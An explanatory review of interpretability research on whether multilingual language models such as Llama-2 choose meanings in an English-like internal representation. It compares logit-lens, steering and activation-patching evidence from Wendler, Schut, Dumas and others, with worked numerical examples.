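# Do multilingual language models make their semantic decisions in an English-like representation?

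## The question and the methods used to study it

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting one small piece at a time from everything before it. Developers train most of these models mainly on English, yet the models also write fluent French, German or Chinese. Researchers disagree about whether a model that answers a French prompt in French uses an English-like representation between input and output.

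English made up 89.7% of the training text for Llama-2, a family of open models from Meta, while German made up 0.17% and Chinese 0.13% (Wendler et al., 2024). That 0.13% still came to 2.6 billion tokens. A model could produce good Chinese from this relatively small share by converting the input to English, working in English, and converting the answer back. Some models already give better results when users tell them to do this explicitly, and many people assumed that models also do it internally without being told. A 2023 article from the Estonian outlet ERR News said the machine "thinks in English and translates the conversation at the last moment into Estonian". *Do Llamas Work in English?*, by Wendler and colleagues, set out to test this assumption. If it is right, English vocabulary, grammar and metaphor could influence what a model writes in every other language. If it is wrong, researchers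 still need to explain how models perform so well in languages they have seen so little of.

In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) set out three possible answers. They describe each one in terms of a "space" because a model represents a meaning as a long list of numbers, which marks a point in a space of many dimensions.

1. The model works in a space centred on English or, more generally, on its dominant training language, the language that makes up most of its training text.
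2. The model works in a language-neutral space. English "cat" and Dutch "kat" then have the same representation.
3. The model works in a space specific to the language of the input, so that it handles a Dutch prompt in Dutch and a French prompt in French.

Schut and colleagues conclude that models choose content words (words that carry meaning, such as nouns and verbs) in a space closest to English, while Wendler and colleagues conclude that models work with shared concepts that are biased towards English. These conclusions are closer than they appear in the numbered list. All languages could share a space that is closer to English than to Chinese, and the same model could process different kinds of words in different ways.

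### What "thinks in English" can mean

Taken literally, the phrase means that the model selects an English word and then translates it, which would lose distinctions that the English word does not make. Mandarin, for example, has separate everyday words for an elder and a younger brother, where English has only "brother". A model that had settled on the English word would have to recover the relative age from somewhere else before it could write the Mandarin.

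A weaker reading is that the model uses its own representation, shared across all its languages, whose points happen to lie closer to English words than to words in other languages. Such a representation could still distinguish elder from younger brothers. Wendler and colleagues have this reading in mind when they allow that English may be a pivot "in a semantic, rather than a purely lexical, sense".

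The phrase can also refer to associations. Badanin, Dzenhaliou and Schlag (2026), in *Benchmarking Concept-Spilling Across Languages in LLMs*, give the example of a model that writes, in French, of trees tied together with *cravates*. The French word means neckties, which makes no sense there, but English "tie" covers both neckties and things that bind. They asked 16 models for five meanings of each translation of 100 English words with many senses, in nine languages. When the target language's own dictionaries did not support a meaning, English dictionaries did about 70% of the time. Asking for five meanings is a deliberate stress test, so we can infer little from that figure about how often ordinary output contains such errors.

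Other languages can also influence a model's English associations. A wedding dress, for example, may be more closely associated with white in one language's texts and with red in another's. *Double Trouble* (2026) compares models trained on English plus one other language, and measures where 1,000 English concepts fall along 50 contrasts such as red versus white. The positions of the English concepts changed depending on the other language.

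A model can be English-like in one of these senses but not in another. It might write French with English-like associations because its French training text contained a lot of translated English, even if no English word ever appears in its middle layers. Its output alone therefore can't establish whether its internal representations are English-like. *I play of the cello* (2026) accordingly treats English bias in a model's internal representations separately from English-like wording and syntax in its output.

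### From token to prediction

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One version of Llama-3.1, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). Words in other languages usually take more tokens than English words. On the word list that Schut and colleagues compiled, Llama-3.1-70B used an average of 1.39 tokens per English word and 2.12 per German word. This complicates any comparison between languages that relies on single tokens.

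The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. The largest Llama-2 has 80 layers and vectors of 8,192 numbers. The vector that the model holds for one token position after a given layer is a hidden state. Each layer computes an update from the hidden states at that position and at all earlier positions, and adds the update to what was there:

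new hidden state = old hidden state + update

The length of the vector never changes, and each layer adds to the old vector instead of writing a fresh one.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by the unembedding matrix W, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary (32,000 in Llama-2). Multiplying a token's row by the hidden state gives that token's score, or "logit", which is higher the more closely the hidden state points in the direction of the row. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. The model uses these probabilities to pick a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

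### The logit lens

Since hidden states have the same length in every layer, nothing prevents a researcher from applying the unembedding matrix too early. In 2020 a blogger who writes as nostalgebraist did this with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and found that the middle layers already yielded sensible guesses at the next token. The post, *interpreting GPT*, named the method the logit lens. Its formula is the model's own output step, applied to a hidden state h from a middle layer:

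p = softmax(W h)

Here p holds one probability for every token in the vocabulary. In practice, the researcher first rescales h the same way the model rescales its final hidden state.

Suppose a model is about to write the French word for "book", and suppose its vocabulary has only three tokens. (The numbers are invented.) At some middle layer, W h gives a score of 4 for "book", 2 for "livre" and 0 for the third token. The probability of "book" is then

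e⁴ / (e⁴ + e² + e⁰) = 54.6 / 63.0 ≈ 0.87

and the same sum gives about 0.12 for "livre" and 0.02 for the third token. Only the gaps between scores matter: a lead of 2 points makes a token about 7.4 times as probable as its rival. If a later layer raises "livre" to 6 and leaves the other scores alone, the order reverses. "Livre" now has a probability of about 0.88 and "book" about 0.12. The model writes "livre", and a reader who sees only the output has no sign that "book" was ever ahead.

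Schut and colleagues record the top token at each layer of such a readout, which here would be "book" and later "livre". Wendler and colleagues track the probabilities of chosen words across layers, so they would also record that "livre" had a probability of 0.12 from the start. Neither record is enough to distinguish the literal reading of "thinks in English" from the weaker one. "Book" would score highest whether the hidden state encoded the English word or encoded the idea of a book and lay somewhat nearer to the English row of the matrix than to the French one.

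A network could rotate its vectors at every layer and undo the rotations at the end. It would produce the same text, but its middle layers would look like nonsense through the lens. *interpreting GPT* offers two reasons why real models mostly don't do this. Layers add to the existing vector, so the meaning of each direction tends to persist from one layer to the next. Training also usually penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few drastic ones. These are reasons to expect the middle layers to roughly agree with the last, though *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) cautions that the agreement may fail in earlier layers.

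### Steering and patching

Other methods alter a hidden state while the model is running and then look at what comes out. Steering adds a vector v to the hidden state:

h becomes h + γv

The number γ sets the strength of the push. Researchers build v by subtracting one hidden state from another, as in Schut and colleagues' example, v = h(love) − h(hate). The subtraction cancels what the two states share, so the result should point from hate towards love. In practice, Schut and colleagues take the difference between sets of sentences to reduce the effect of any single sentence's quirks. The same method can produce a vector for a language, such as h(Dutch) − h(English).

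The book example shows the arithmetic. Suppose that v adds 1 point to the score of "livre" for each unit of γ and leaves "book" where it is. With γ = 4, "livre" climbs from 2 to 6 and overtakes "book". (This is exact only at the last layer and without the rescaling step. After a push in the middle of the network, the remaining layers transform the change before it reaches the output.)

Researchers can use steering to test whether a model's representation is English-like because the sentences used to build v can be in a different language from the output. They can build one vector for "animal" from English sentences and another from French ones, add each in turn to the hidden states of a French prompt, and count how often the French output mentions an animal. Schut and colleagues reason that the two vectors should steer the output equally well if the space is language-neutral.

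Activation patching copies a hidden state from one run of the model into another. Lincroft and colleagues explain it with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in", which leads to "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which leads to "Rome". The researcher runs both, then runs the Colosseum prompt again with one hidden state replaced by its counterpart from the Eiffel Tower run. If the model now answers "Paris", that hidden state carried enough information to change the answer. If it still answers "Rome", the relevant information was somewhere else, and the researcher tries another layer or position.

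Schut and colleagues use a variant, causal tracing, to locate facts. They add random noise to the subject of a prompt such as "The capital of Canada is", so that the model no longer produces "Ottawa". Then they restore the original hidden state at one layer and one position, and measure how much of the probability of "Ottawa" this recovers.

Patching between languages is harder to interpret than the Paris example suggests. A hidden state taken from a run that produces good German may carry the content of the sentence, the instruction to write German, or both, so an improvement after the patch could come from either. To separate the two, Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, vary the donor, the run that supplies the copied state. They take a sentence that a model translates well in one direction and badly in another, and copy the last hidden state of the prompt from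 the good run into the bad one. Then they repeat the copy with a state from a different sentence, and again with an average over many sentences. A different sentence cannot supply the right content, so if its state changes the output as much as the matched one does, the effect must come from something the runs share, such as a signal for the output language. They also try steering, which adds the average difference between good and bad runs to the existing state and leaves the sentence's own information in place.

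### Reading a state and changing it

The logit lens only reads a model's internal state, while steering and patching change it. Only changing the state can show that the model uses the information there. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers prompted Claude, the company's own model, to pick a sport silently and then name it. Just before the answer, a relative of the logit lens ranked "Soccer" first, and Claude answered "soccer". This correlation did not establish that the "Soccer" pattern influenced the answer, since the pattern might have reflected a decision made elsewhere in the network. The researchers then replaced it with an equally strong "Rugby" pattern, and the answer changed to rugby, which showed that the pattern did influence the answer.

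A model may use a piece of information for one purpose and ignore it for another. Anthropic swapped "Spanish" for "French" while Claude was processing a Spanish passage. Claude then answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Finding the name of a language in the middle layers therefore doesn't show that the model uses it to write.

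How accurately a classifier can read information from a model's hidden states may not show whether the model uses that information. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) documents this in image models that count objects. In the middle layers, patching the hidden states for the objects flipped the model's answer, even though a simple classifier could recover little about the count from them. In the final layer, the classifier could read the count from the objects' hidden states with high accuracy, but patching them no longer affected the answer.

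Intervention results also need careful interpretation. In *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026), a classifier could identify with 100% accuracy which task a model had picked up from examples in its prompt, but patching any single position transferred the task 0% of the time. The information was spread across positions, so the transfer worked only when the researchers patched nearly all of them together. A failed patch is therefore weak evidence that a model does not use the patched information. When altering a component does flip a behaviour, researchers have a way to control that behaviour, but other components might play the same role, as *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues. Steering can also push hidden states into regions that the model never reaches in normal use, a risk that Schut and colleagues acknowledge.

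The two papers at the centre of the dispute use different methods. Wendler and colleagues read a model's hidden states and measure their geometry without altering them. Schut and colleagues also read the hidden states, but then alter them to steer the model's output.

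## The case for a shared concept space that lies closer to English

Wendler and colleagues studied Llama-2 at three sizes, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and 32, 40 and 80 layers respectively. They wanted to use the logit lens to find out which language is most probable at a middle layer. This required prompts with one obvious next word that belonged to only one language. Ordinary text seldom meets these conditions. For example, the token "an" is common in English, French and German.

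### Prompts with one right answer

In the translation task, the prompt lists four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word, "fleur" (flower), and the model has to supply the Chinese, "花". The repetition task has the same layout with Chinese on both sides, so the model only has to copy the last word. In the fill-in task, the prompt is a sentence with a gap, such as a description of something that grows in gardens and that people give as a gift, and the model has to supply the missing word. The researchers also ran all three tasks in German, French and Russian.

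To choose the words, they searched Llama-2's vocabulary for single-token Chinese words with single-token English translations and found 139, mostly nouns. They translated these into the other languages and dropped every word that starts with the same token as its English equivalent, because the lens could not tell the two languages apart in those cases. For example, French "photographier" and English "photograph" both start with the token "photo". That left 104 German, 56 French and 115 Russian words.

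Many of these words take several tokens, so the researchers added up the probabilities of all the tokens that could begin the word. For "flower" these include "f", "fl" and "flow". This slightly overestimates the word's probability, since "f" also begins many other words.

### English first, then Chinese

When the 7B model translates "fleur", the lens shows "flower" as the top token in the intermediate layers and "花" only at the end. Averaged over all words, the pattern is the same in the translation and fill-in tasks and at all three model sizes. In the first half of the layers, neither the Chinese word nor its English equivalent has any noticeable probability. The probability of the English word then rises sharply around the middle and declines again, while that of the Chinese word grows slowly, overtakes it and jumps in the last five layers. Wendler and colleagues found the same pattern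 with German, French and Russian, and in Mistral-7B, a model from a different developer. Llama-2 translates much less accurately into Estonian, but English came first there too.

The exception was the repetition task in Chinese, where the probability of the Chinese word rose as early as that of the English one, or earlier. Wendler and colleagues suggest that tokenization may explain this, because all their Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian ones. Their Estonian results fit this explanation poorly. Only one of 99 Estonian words was a single token, yet Estonian also overtook English in the middle layers when the 7B model had to copy. Whatever the cause, a model can evidently produce some words without English leading first, though copying is the task that depends least on what the word means.

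### Three phases and token energy

For a closer look, Wendler and colleagues took the 70B model as it translated into Chinese and measured two more quantities at each layer. One is entropy, which describes how widely the lens's probabilities are spread over the vocabulary. If all 32,000 tokens were equally likely, entropy would be about 15 bits. One bit corresponds to an even choice between two tokens, and two bits to an even choice among four. The other quantity, token energy, describes how much of the hidden state bears on the next token at all. Together they divide the layers into three phases:

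| Layers | Entropy | Token energy | Leading language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits | about 20% | none |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | about 20% | English |
| 71–80 | low | rises to about 30% | Chinese |

Token energy depends on angles. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. A hidden state at right angles to every token's vector (its row in the unembedding matrix) would give every token a score of zero, however much information it held. Wendler and colleagues therefore compare the hidden state h with the token vectors, and use the token vectors' similarity to one another as the yardstick:

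E(h)² = (average squared cosine between h and the token vectors) / (average squared cosine between pairs of token vectors)

In matrix form this is

E(h)² = (v / d) × ‖Ŵh‖² / ‖ŴŴᵀ‖²

where Ŵ is the unembedding matrix with every row scaled to length 1, v is the number of tokens, d is the length of the list of numbers in h, and the double bars with the exponent mean the sum of the squared entries. (The factor d appears because the model rescales h so that its squared entries add up to d.) An energy of 100% means that the hidden state lies as close to the token vectors as a typical token vector does.

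The lens can give an English word a high probability even when the hidden state has low token energy, as a small invented example shows. Suppose the vocabulary contains only "book", with the vector (1, 0, 0), and "livre", with the vector (0, 1, 0), and the hidden state is (3, 1, 9). "Book" scores 3 and "livre" scores 1, so the lens gives "book" a probability of 0.88. The 9 affects neither score, although it makes up 81/91, or 89%, of the hidden state's squared length. The average squared cosine is 0.055 between the hidden state and the two tokens, and 0.5 among the token vectors, including each vector paired with itself. Dividing the first average by the second gives an E(h)² of 0.11, so token energy is about 33%. Later layers could still use whatever the 9 encodes, such as the instruction to write French.

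In Llama-2, an energy of 20% means that the average squared cosine between the hidden state and the token vectors is 0.2², or 4%, of the average between the token vectors themselves. Most of the hidden state points in directions that don't affect the next token, which leaves room for context, the target language and a fuller representation of the meaning. The low energy is the main reason Wendler and colleagues don't conclude that Llama-2 translates into English and starts again from the English word. If it did, we would expect the middle layers to hold little besides that word.

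They propose that the first phase assembles tokens into words and larger units. In the second phase, the hidden state represents a concept and lies near the tokens for it in any language. English tokens are nearest because the training data contained so much English. In the last phase, the model maps the concept to a word in the target language and discards unneeded information, so token energy rises. On this account, the model works with "concepts that are biased toward English", and the English word appears in the lens as a side effect of that bias.

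Token energy supports only part of this account. It was equally low in the first 40 layers, where the lens finds no relevant word in any language, so a low value isn't evidence of a concept. It also reached only about 30% at the end, when the model had settled on a Chinese word, so a hidden state could contain a chosen English word along with much other information and still have an energy of 20%. The measurement rules out that the middle layers hold only an English word, but it doesn't show whether the rest is a language-neutral concept. Wendler and colleagues acknowledge that they know little about how the proposed concept space is organised.

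### Changing the language and the concept separately

A stronger test changes the concept while keeping the language fixed, or the reverse. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2025) used activation patching to do this in Llama-2 7B. In one prompt, the model had to translate the German word for "book" into Italian, and in another, the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. They copied the hidden state at the last token of the book prompt into the lemon prompt, one layer at a time, and repeated this for 200 pairs of prompts with different words.

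With patches before layer 12, the model still wrote "lemon" in Chinese. Patches from about layer 12 made it write "limone", Italian for "lemon", and patches from about layer 16 made it write "libro", Italian for "book". At the last position, then, the output language appears a few layers before the concept. The two steps overlapped more in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B.

Qian and Scherrer found a more complicated order when they patched newer models that were translating whole sentences. In Gemma-3 4B, a Google model with 34 layers, patching in a hidden state from a run with English output switched the output to English from about layer 16, even when the state came from an unrelated sentence. Content began to transfer one layer later. Switches to other languages mostly took effect only at layers 22 to 24, and they often failed. At best, 44% of outputs changed from Khmer to Chinese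 and 12% from Norwegian Nynorsk to Swedish. Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 9B showed the same order at different depths. So the models first form a general signal for English that doesn't depend on the sentence's content, then the content, then the particular target language.

### The averaging test

Dumas and colleagues compare two hypotheses that both fit the "limone" and "libro" results. Concepts may be separable from language, so that the model identifies the concept of a book regardless of the input language and then finds the word for it in the output language. Or concepts may be bound to a language, so that the model represents something like "German *Buch*" and applies a German-to-Italian translation to it. With ten languages, the model would need ten mappings from concepts to words if concepts are separable, but 90 mappings, one for each ordered pair of languages, if they are language-bound.

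Dumas and colleagues first moved the patch from the end of the prompt to the last token of the word to be translated, replacing the hidden state there in a chosen layer and all later ones. The model then wrote "book" in Chinese, as both hypotheses predict. Next, they replaced the single hidden state with an average over several prompts about the same concept. The input languages were German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and the output languages were Italian, Finnish, Spanish, Russian and Korean.

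If concepts are separable, each of these hidden states is roughly a concept part plus a language part, and averaging leaves the concept part intact:

average = z(book) + average of z(language)

Averaging across languages raised the probability of the right Chinese word. If concepts were language-bound, there would be no common z(book) for the average to preserve. The average would blend German *Buch*, Spanish *libro* and the others, and a mechanism built to translate from one particular language should handle that blend badly. Averaging over different example words within a single language pair brought no such gain, so the improvement came from mixing languages, not from averaging itself. The result also held in Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B, which was trained specifically for many languages.

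The averaged states also worked for answers longer than one word. Dumas and colleagues inserted them into a prompt that asks for a dictionary definition, and Llama-2 7B wrote definitions that were about as close to the reference definitions as those it wrote when given the word itself, or closer.

In the original test, Chinese was both the output language and one of the five input languages, so part of the average came from the Chinese word the model was supposed to produce. Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *When Meanings Meet* by leaving English and both languages of the target prompt out of the average. They used 398 concepts and counted an answer as correct only if the whole word was right. They tested 26 versions of EuroLLM-1.7B, a model for European languages, saved at successive points in its training. From early in training onwards, the averaged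 states did at least as well as ordinary translation for most language pairs.

Körner and colleagues also read the outputs and found that some of the apparent gains did not reflect better translation. French "avocat" means both "lawyer" and "avocado", and the patch changed the model's translation from "avocado" to "attorney", the answer in the data. An average over many languages favours "attorney" because few of them use one word for both meanings. The patch also led the model to translate French "tour" as "tower" instead of copying it unchanged. These cases weaken the claim that averaging produces a cleaner concept, but they still support separability, because the average carried a meaning that the languages share and the model could express it.

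### What the averaging test leaves open

The test counts against concepts that are bound to the input language. It can't show that the shared concepts are neutral. Suppose every hidden state also contains a common shift b towards English:

state for *Buch* = z(book) + b + z(German)

Every state contributes the same b, so the average over languages contains b in full. Even a model that turned each input into the English word "book" would pass the test. All five input languages would lead to much the same hidden state, so the average would hardly differ from any one of them, and the last layers would translate "book" into Chinese as usual. The result is therefore compatible with a neutral concept space, with the English-leaning one that Wendler and colleagues describe, and with literal translation through English.

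Körner and colleagues come closer to testing the lean towards English, because they also patched in hidden states from a prompt that only copies English words. When EuroLLM, whose training text was between a third and a half English, had to write Chinese or Russian, these English states did no better than the average over other languages, and sometimes worse. In OLMo-2 7B, whose training corpus was English with only stray text in other languages, the English states generally worked better than the average, especially early in training. However, the output in the OLMo-2 tests was always English, which gives English states an advantage unrelated to how the model represents concepts. In Apertus 8B, whose training text covers 1,811 languages, the difference was much smaller under the same conditions.

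Logit lens results also vary by model. Bayazit and colleagues repeated the controlled translation task with non-English source and target languages. English words remained strong competitors in Llama-2 7B, but were weaker in Aya-23 8B and weaker still in Apertus 8B. This order is what one would expect if the lean toward English comes from the amount of English in training, as Wendler and colleagues suppose, though the three models also differ in other ways.

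Nearly all of this evidence comes from single words, mostly nouns. Dumas and colleagues used a list of 200 things that are easy to picture, and they note that they did not test concepts tied to one language, such as German *Waldeinsamkeit*, the feeling of being alone in the woods and close to nature. Schut and colleagues, who reject a universal concept space because of their steering results, add that a task with a single correct token may reveal little about how a model writes open-ended text.

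## The case that content words are chosen in English

Schut and colleagues studied how models choose words when many continuations are possible. They built a dataset, LLM-Insight, around 72 target words, ranging from "bus" to "thermodynamics". For each word it has ten unfinished sentences as prompts, and ten complete sentences that contain the word, in English, French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the sentences and native speakers corrected them. The prompts are meant to allow unrelated words. After "She took a", for example, a model can write "bus" or "walk". "He went to the bank to withdraw" is a poor prompt because only "money" fits.

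They tested four open models whose developers had focused on different numbers of languages: 23 for Aya-23-35B, eight for Llama-3.1-70B, five for Mixtral-8x22B and only English for Gemma-2-27B. French and German are among the main training languages of Aya, Llama and Mixtral, but Dutch and Mandarin are among the main training languages of Aya only. All four models date from 2024. Mistral AI retired Mixtral in March 2025, according to its documentation page *Mixtral 8x22B*.

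### A French sentence about a boat

One of the French prompts was "Le bateau naviguait en douceur sur l'" ("The boat sailed smoothly on the"). Llama continued with "eau au calme du lac. Le soleil" (roughly "water in the calm of the lake. The sun"). Schut and colleagues applied the logit lens at every layer for each generated token. For "eau", "lac" and "soleil", the lens showed the English words "water", "lake" and "sun" at earlier layers than the French ones. For "du" ("of the") and "le" ("the"), no English equivalent came first. The model seemed to choose the content of the sentence in English and the grammar in French.

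French grammar complicates this reading. The model had already written the masculine article "le" when the lens showed "sun", so the next noun had to be masculine, but the English word has no gender. Information about French must therefore have influenced the choice of noun, either because the model had selected "soleil" before writing "le" or because "le" ruled out feminine nouns.

In a Dutch example, Llama continued the prompt "Ze telen hun eigen" ("They grow their own") with text about fruit and vegetables. The lens showed English "they" for the pronoun but no "and" for Dutch "en", so at least one function word had an English equivalent in the middle layers. Schut and colleagues also count "fruit" as a word selected in English, though it is spelled the same in Dutch. "Growing" appeared several tokens before the model wrote "kweken" ("grow"), which they take as a hint that the model plans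 words ahead in English. But "telen" also means "grow", so "growing" may have been left over from the prompt.

### How the scoring works

To go beyond single examples, Schut and colleagues had each model generate 720 sentences, as many as the dataset has prompts in one language. They then measured English routing, the share of generated words for which an English equivalent appears in the logit-lens readout of the layers. For each word, they collected the decoded tokens and used an English dictionary to identify the English ones. GPT-4o received this list, the generated word and its context, picked the closest English word and graded the match from 1 to 5. A grade of 4 or 5 counted as English routing. The instructions for Dutch included these examples:

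| Dutch word | Meaning | Closest word in the list | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| bleek | turned out | turned | 5 |
| waarop | on which | how | 4 |
| vaas | vase | vessel | 3 |
| vrienden | friends | families | 2 |
| werd | was | none | 1 |

They chose GPT-4o because translation software often gave only one translation per word and missed close synonyms. They checked 100 of its grades by hand and found them accurate. Still, the threshold is generous in places. For example, "how" counts as a match for "waarop", though only a loose one.

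Homographs, words spelled the same in English and the output language, also complicate the results. When a model writes Dutch "water", the "water" in its middle layers could be Dutch or English. Schut and colleagues mark the share of each result that homographs could explain. The problem doesn't arise in Mandarin, so its scores are the easiest to interpret.

The score records only whether an English equivalent appeared in any layer. It doesn't require the English word to come before the output word, or to be the top word in more than one layer. The lists in the GPT-4o instructions have 11 to 14 entries, so some matches will be accidental, and Schut and colleagues report no chance baseline. They could have estimated one by grading each word against the list for a different word. They also don't report how often a third language appears, such as German when the model is writing Dutch. Comparing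 that rate with the rate for English would show whether English is special or whether equivalents from several languages are present together.

### Results by model and by type of word

The shares of generated words that counted as English-routed were as follows, with margins of about 0.01:

| Model | Dutch | French | German | Mandarin | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
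| Mixtral-8x22B | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Aya-23-35B | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.50 |

Without a baseline for accidental matches, these numbers may overstate the true shares. If an unrelated list contained a match for 20% of words (an invented figure), Llama's average of 0.55 would correspond to a true share of about 0.44, since 0.44 + 0.56 × 0.20 ≈ 0.55. The differences between models are harder to explain by chance. Gemma's share in Mandarin is 30 percentage points above Aya's, so accidental matches would have to be far more common in Gemma to produce that gap.

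Uneven tokenization is another possible source of error. It may inflate individual scores, but it doesn't explain how the models rank. The lens shows one token at a time, so it can display a whole English word more easily than a Mandarin word that the model splits into pieces. Gemma has a single token for 50 of the 64 Mandarin forms of the target words and Aya for 47, yet their English-routing shares are 0.71 and 0.41. Mixtral has a single token for none of them, and its share is slightly below Gemma's.

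English equivalents of nouns and verbs often appeared in the readout. In Aya and Llama, equivalents of prepositions, determiners such as "the", and conjunctions seldom did. The method may explain some of that gap, because French "du" has no one-word English equivalent for the lens to show. But that explanation doesn't apply to Dutch "en", which translates as "and".

Schut and colleagues conclude that function words in general do not pass through English, but the averages for Mixtral and Gemma seem too high for that to be true of those models. If function words made up 40% of Gemma's text, an overall share of 0.70 would require at least a quarter of them to count as English-routed, even if every content word did (0.60 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.70). The idea that models choose content words in English and function words in the language of the text therefore fits Aya and Llama better than Mixtral and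 Gemma.

Schut's Oxford doctoral thesis, *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge* (2025), has a chapter on the same experiments but states the conclusion more carefully. The original paper says the hypothesis of an English-centred space is true. The thesis says the mechanism is "more nuanced" and depends on the part of speech. Models "tend to" make decisions about meaning in regions close to English, but they appear to process grammar in a way more specific to each language.

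### Why the models differ

One of the two explanations that Schut and colleagues offer for the differences between models is the training mix. The averages fall as the number of main training languages rises, from 0.70 for Gemma with one language to 0.50 for Aya with 23. However, Schut and colleagues point out that the training mix doesn't explain the gap between Mixtral and Llama, since French and German are main training languages for both.

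The scores for individual languages fit the training explanation less well than the averages do. Dutch is one of Aya's main languages and not one of Llama's, yet Aya has the higher share in Dutch. It is also Aya's highest score and Llama's lowest. Homographs can't explain the difference, because both models were writing Dutch. In Mixtral, the share is 0.71 for German, a main training language, and 0.69 for Dutch and Mandarin, which are not main training languages. A broad training mix may reduce English routing overall, but training on a particular language doesn't reliably reduce it for that language.

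The other possible explanation is size, but size alone doesn't account for the results. Schut and colleagues describe Mixtral and Gemma as smaller models, which may rely on English more because they have less room for separate representations. Mistral AI's *Cheaper, Better, Faster, Stronger* (2024) puts Mixtral at 141 billion parameters, the most of the four models and twice as many as Llama. Mixtral is a "mixture of experts", a network that sends each token through only some of its parts, and it is smaller than Llama only if we count the 39 billion parameters it uses at a time. Aya has 35 billion parameters, fewer than Mixtral by either count, yet it has the lowest average. Size could still matter in combination with training, but four models that differ in both are too few to separate the two effects.

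### Steering with vectors from different languages

Schut and colleagues used steering to test whether the English words influence what the model writes. They combined a topic vector, which pushes the output towards a target word, with a language vector for the desired output language. When the target word had a natural opposite, as "good" has "bad", they subtracted the opposite. For words without one, such as "thermodynamics", they used a general set of sentences as the contrast.

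The topic vector could come from any of the five languages, whatever the language of the prompt. Schut and colleagues counted an attempt as a success if the generated sentence contained the target word and the text was not stuttering or incoherent. They used five held-out words, with 50 prompts, to set the strength of the vectors, choosing 5 for the topic vector and 10 for the language vector.

English topic vectors generally steered the model best, even better than vectors from the language it was writing. If a French topic vector is worse than an English one at making the model write a French word, the model's choice of that word probably depends on something closer to English than to French. This is the strongest evidence Schut and colleagues have, because it comes from changing the model's output. They show the success rates in bar charts but don't state them in the text, and they say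 only that English generally works better, so it is hard to judge how large the effect is or how consistently it holds across languages.

They tried topic vectors at every fifth layer and language vectors at every second, and reported the results for the best layers. On average, steering succeeded at 20–40% of layers, and English vectors were the least sensitive to the choice of layer. Picking the best layers probably doesn't create the English advantage and, if anything, should help the other languages more, because their vectors depend more on finding the right layer. But the reported results come from the layers where steering worked best, and a vector may work differently at other layers. In separate experiments on image-recognition networks, Schut found that vectors for the same concept from different layers did not have equivalent effects.

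The test also measures words more directly than meanings. By the stated criterion, a sentence about a dog would fail for the target "animal" unless it also contained that word. Some target words are spelled the same in English and the output language, including 14 in Dutch and about as many in French, one of which is "animal". For these words, a vector that only raised the score of an English token could succeed without any translation. German also has near matches, such as "Bus" and "Taxi", which differ from English only in the capital letter. Mandarin has no such matches, so an English advantage there would need another explanation.

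Schut and colleagues also compared topic vectors across languages and found a cosine similarity of about 0.8 between vectors for the same topic. Unrelated vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions would usually have a similarity close to 0. At 0.8, about 64% of one vector's squared length lies along the other, so most of what a topic vector encodes is common to the languages. Part of the remainder depends on the language of the sentences it was derived from, and adding the corresponding language vector brought the topic vectors closer together. The similarity alone doesn't show that English is the centre of this shared component.

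### Capital cities

Schut and colleagues tested whether models store facts separately for each language, using prompts such as "The capital of Canada is" and their translations. They used causal tracing, which damages the input and then restores one hidden state at a time, and found that similar layers mattered in every language. Restoring the state at the country's name had the most effect in the middle layers. A second effect appeared later, probably as the model recalled the capital.

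They then mixed the hidden states from two languages. If each state is the sum of a fact part and a language part, as in Dumas and colleagues' averaging test, mixing a share α of the Dutch state with a share 1 − α of the English one gives

h(Ottawa) + α h(Dutch) + (1 − α) h(English)

Changing α changes the language but leaves the fact intact. If the two prompts encoded the fact in unrelated ways, a half-and-half mixture should often produce a wrong answer. But accuracy with mixed states generally lay between the accuracies for the two languages. The models seem to use a shared representation of the fact for both languages, which fits Wendler and colleagues' account at least as well as a purely English one.

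All the models were most likely to answer in English when given mixed states, and Schut and colleagues treat this as further evidence of an English-centred space. It is weaker evidence than the steering result, because a model might retrieve the capital from a neutral representation and then prefer English when it has to choose an output language. In Qian and Scherrer's patching experiments, a general signal for English took effect before the content of a translation, which shows that such a preference need not depend on the content. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that models often reply in English to prompts in other languages. They chose not to correct for it because a correction could change the behaviour they wanted to study.

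### Suggested consequences for users

Schut and colleagues connect their findings to weaknesses that other researchers had documented in language models, including lower accuracy and less natural writing in languages other than English, and a bias towards Western culture. The link between these weaknesses and English-centred hidden states is plausible, but none of the experiments tests it. The target words are mostly everyday ones such as "chair" and "water", and the steering test checks whether a word appears, not what attitudes or cultural assumptions the text contains. A model could also perform worse in Dutch because it has read less Dutch. To show that English routing causes the weaknesses, researchers would have to reduce that routing in a model and see whether the output improves.

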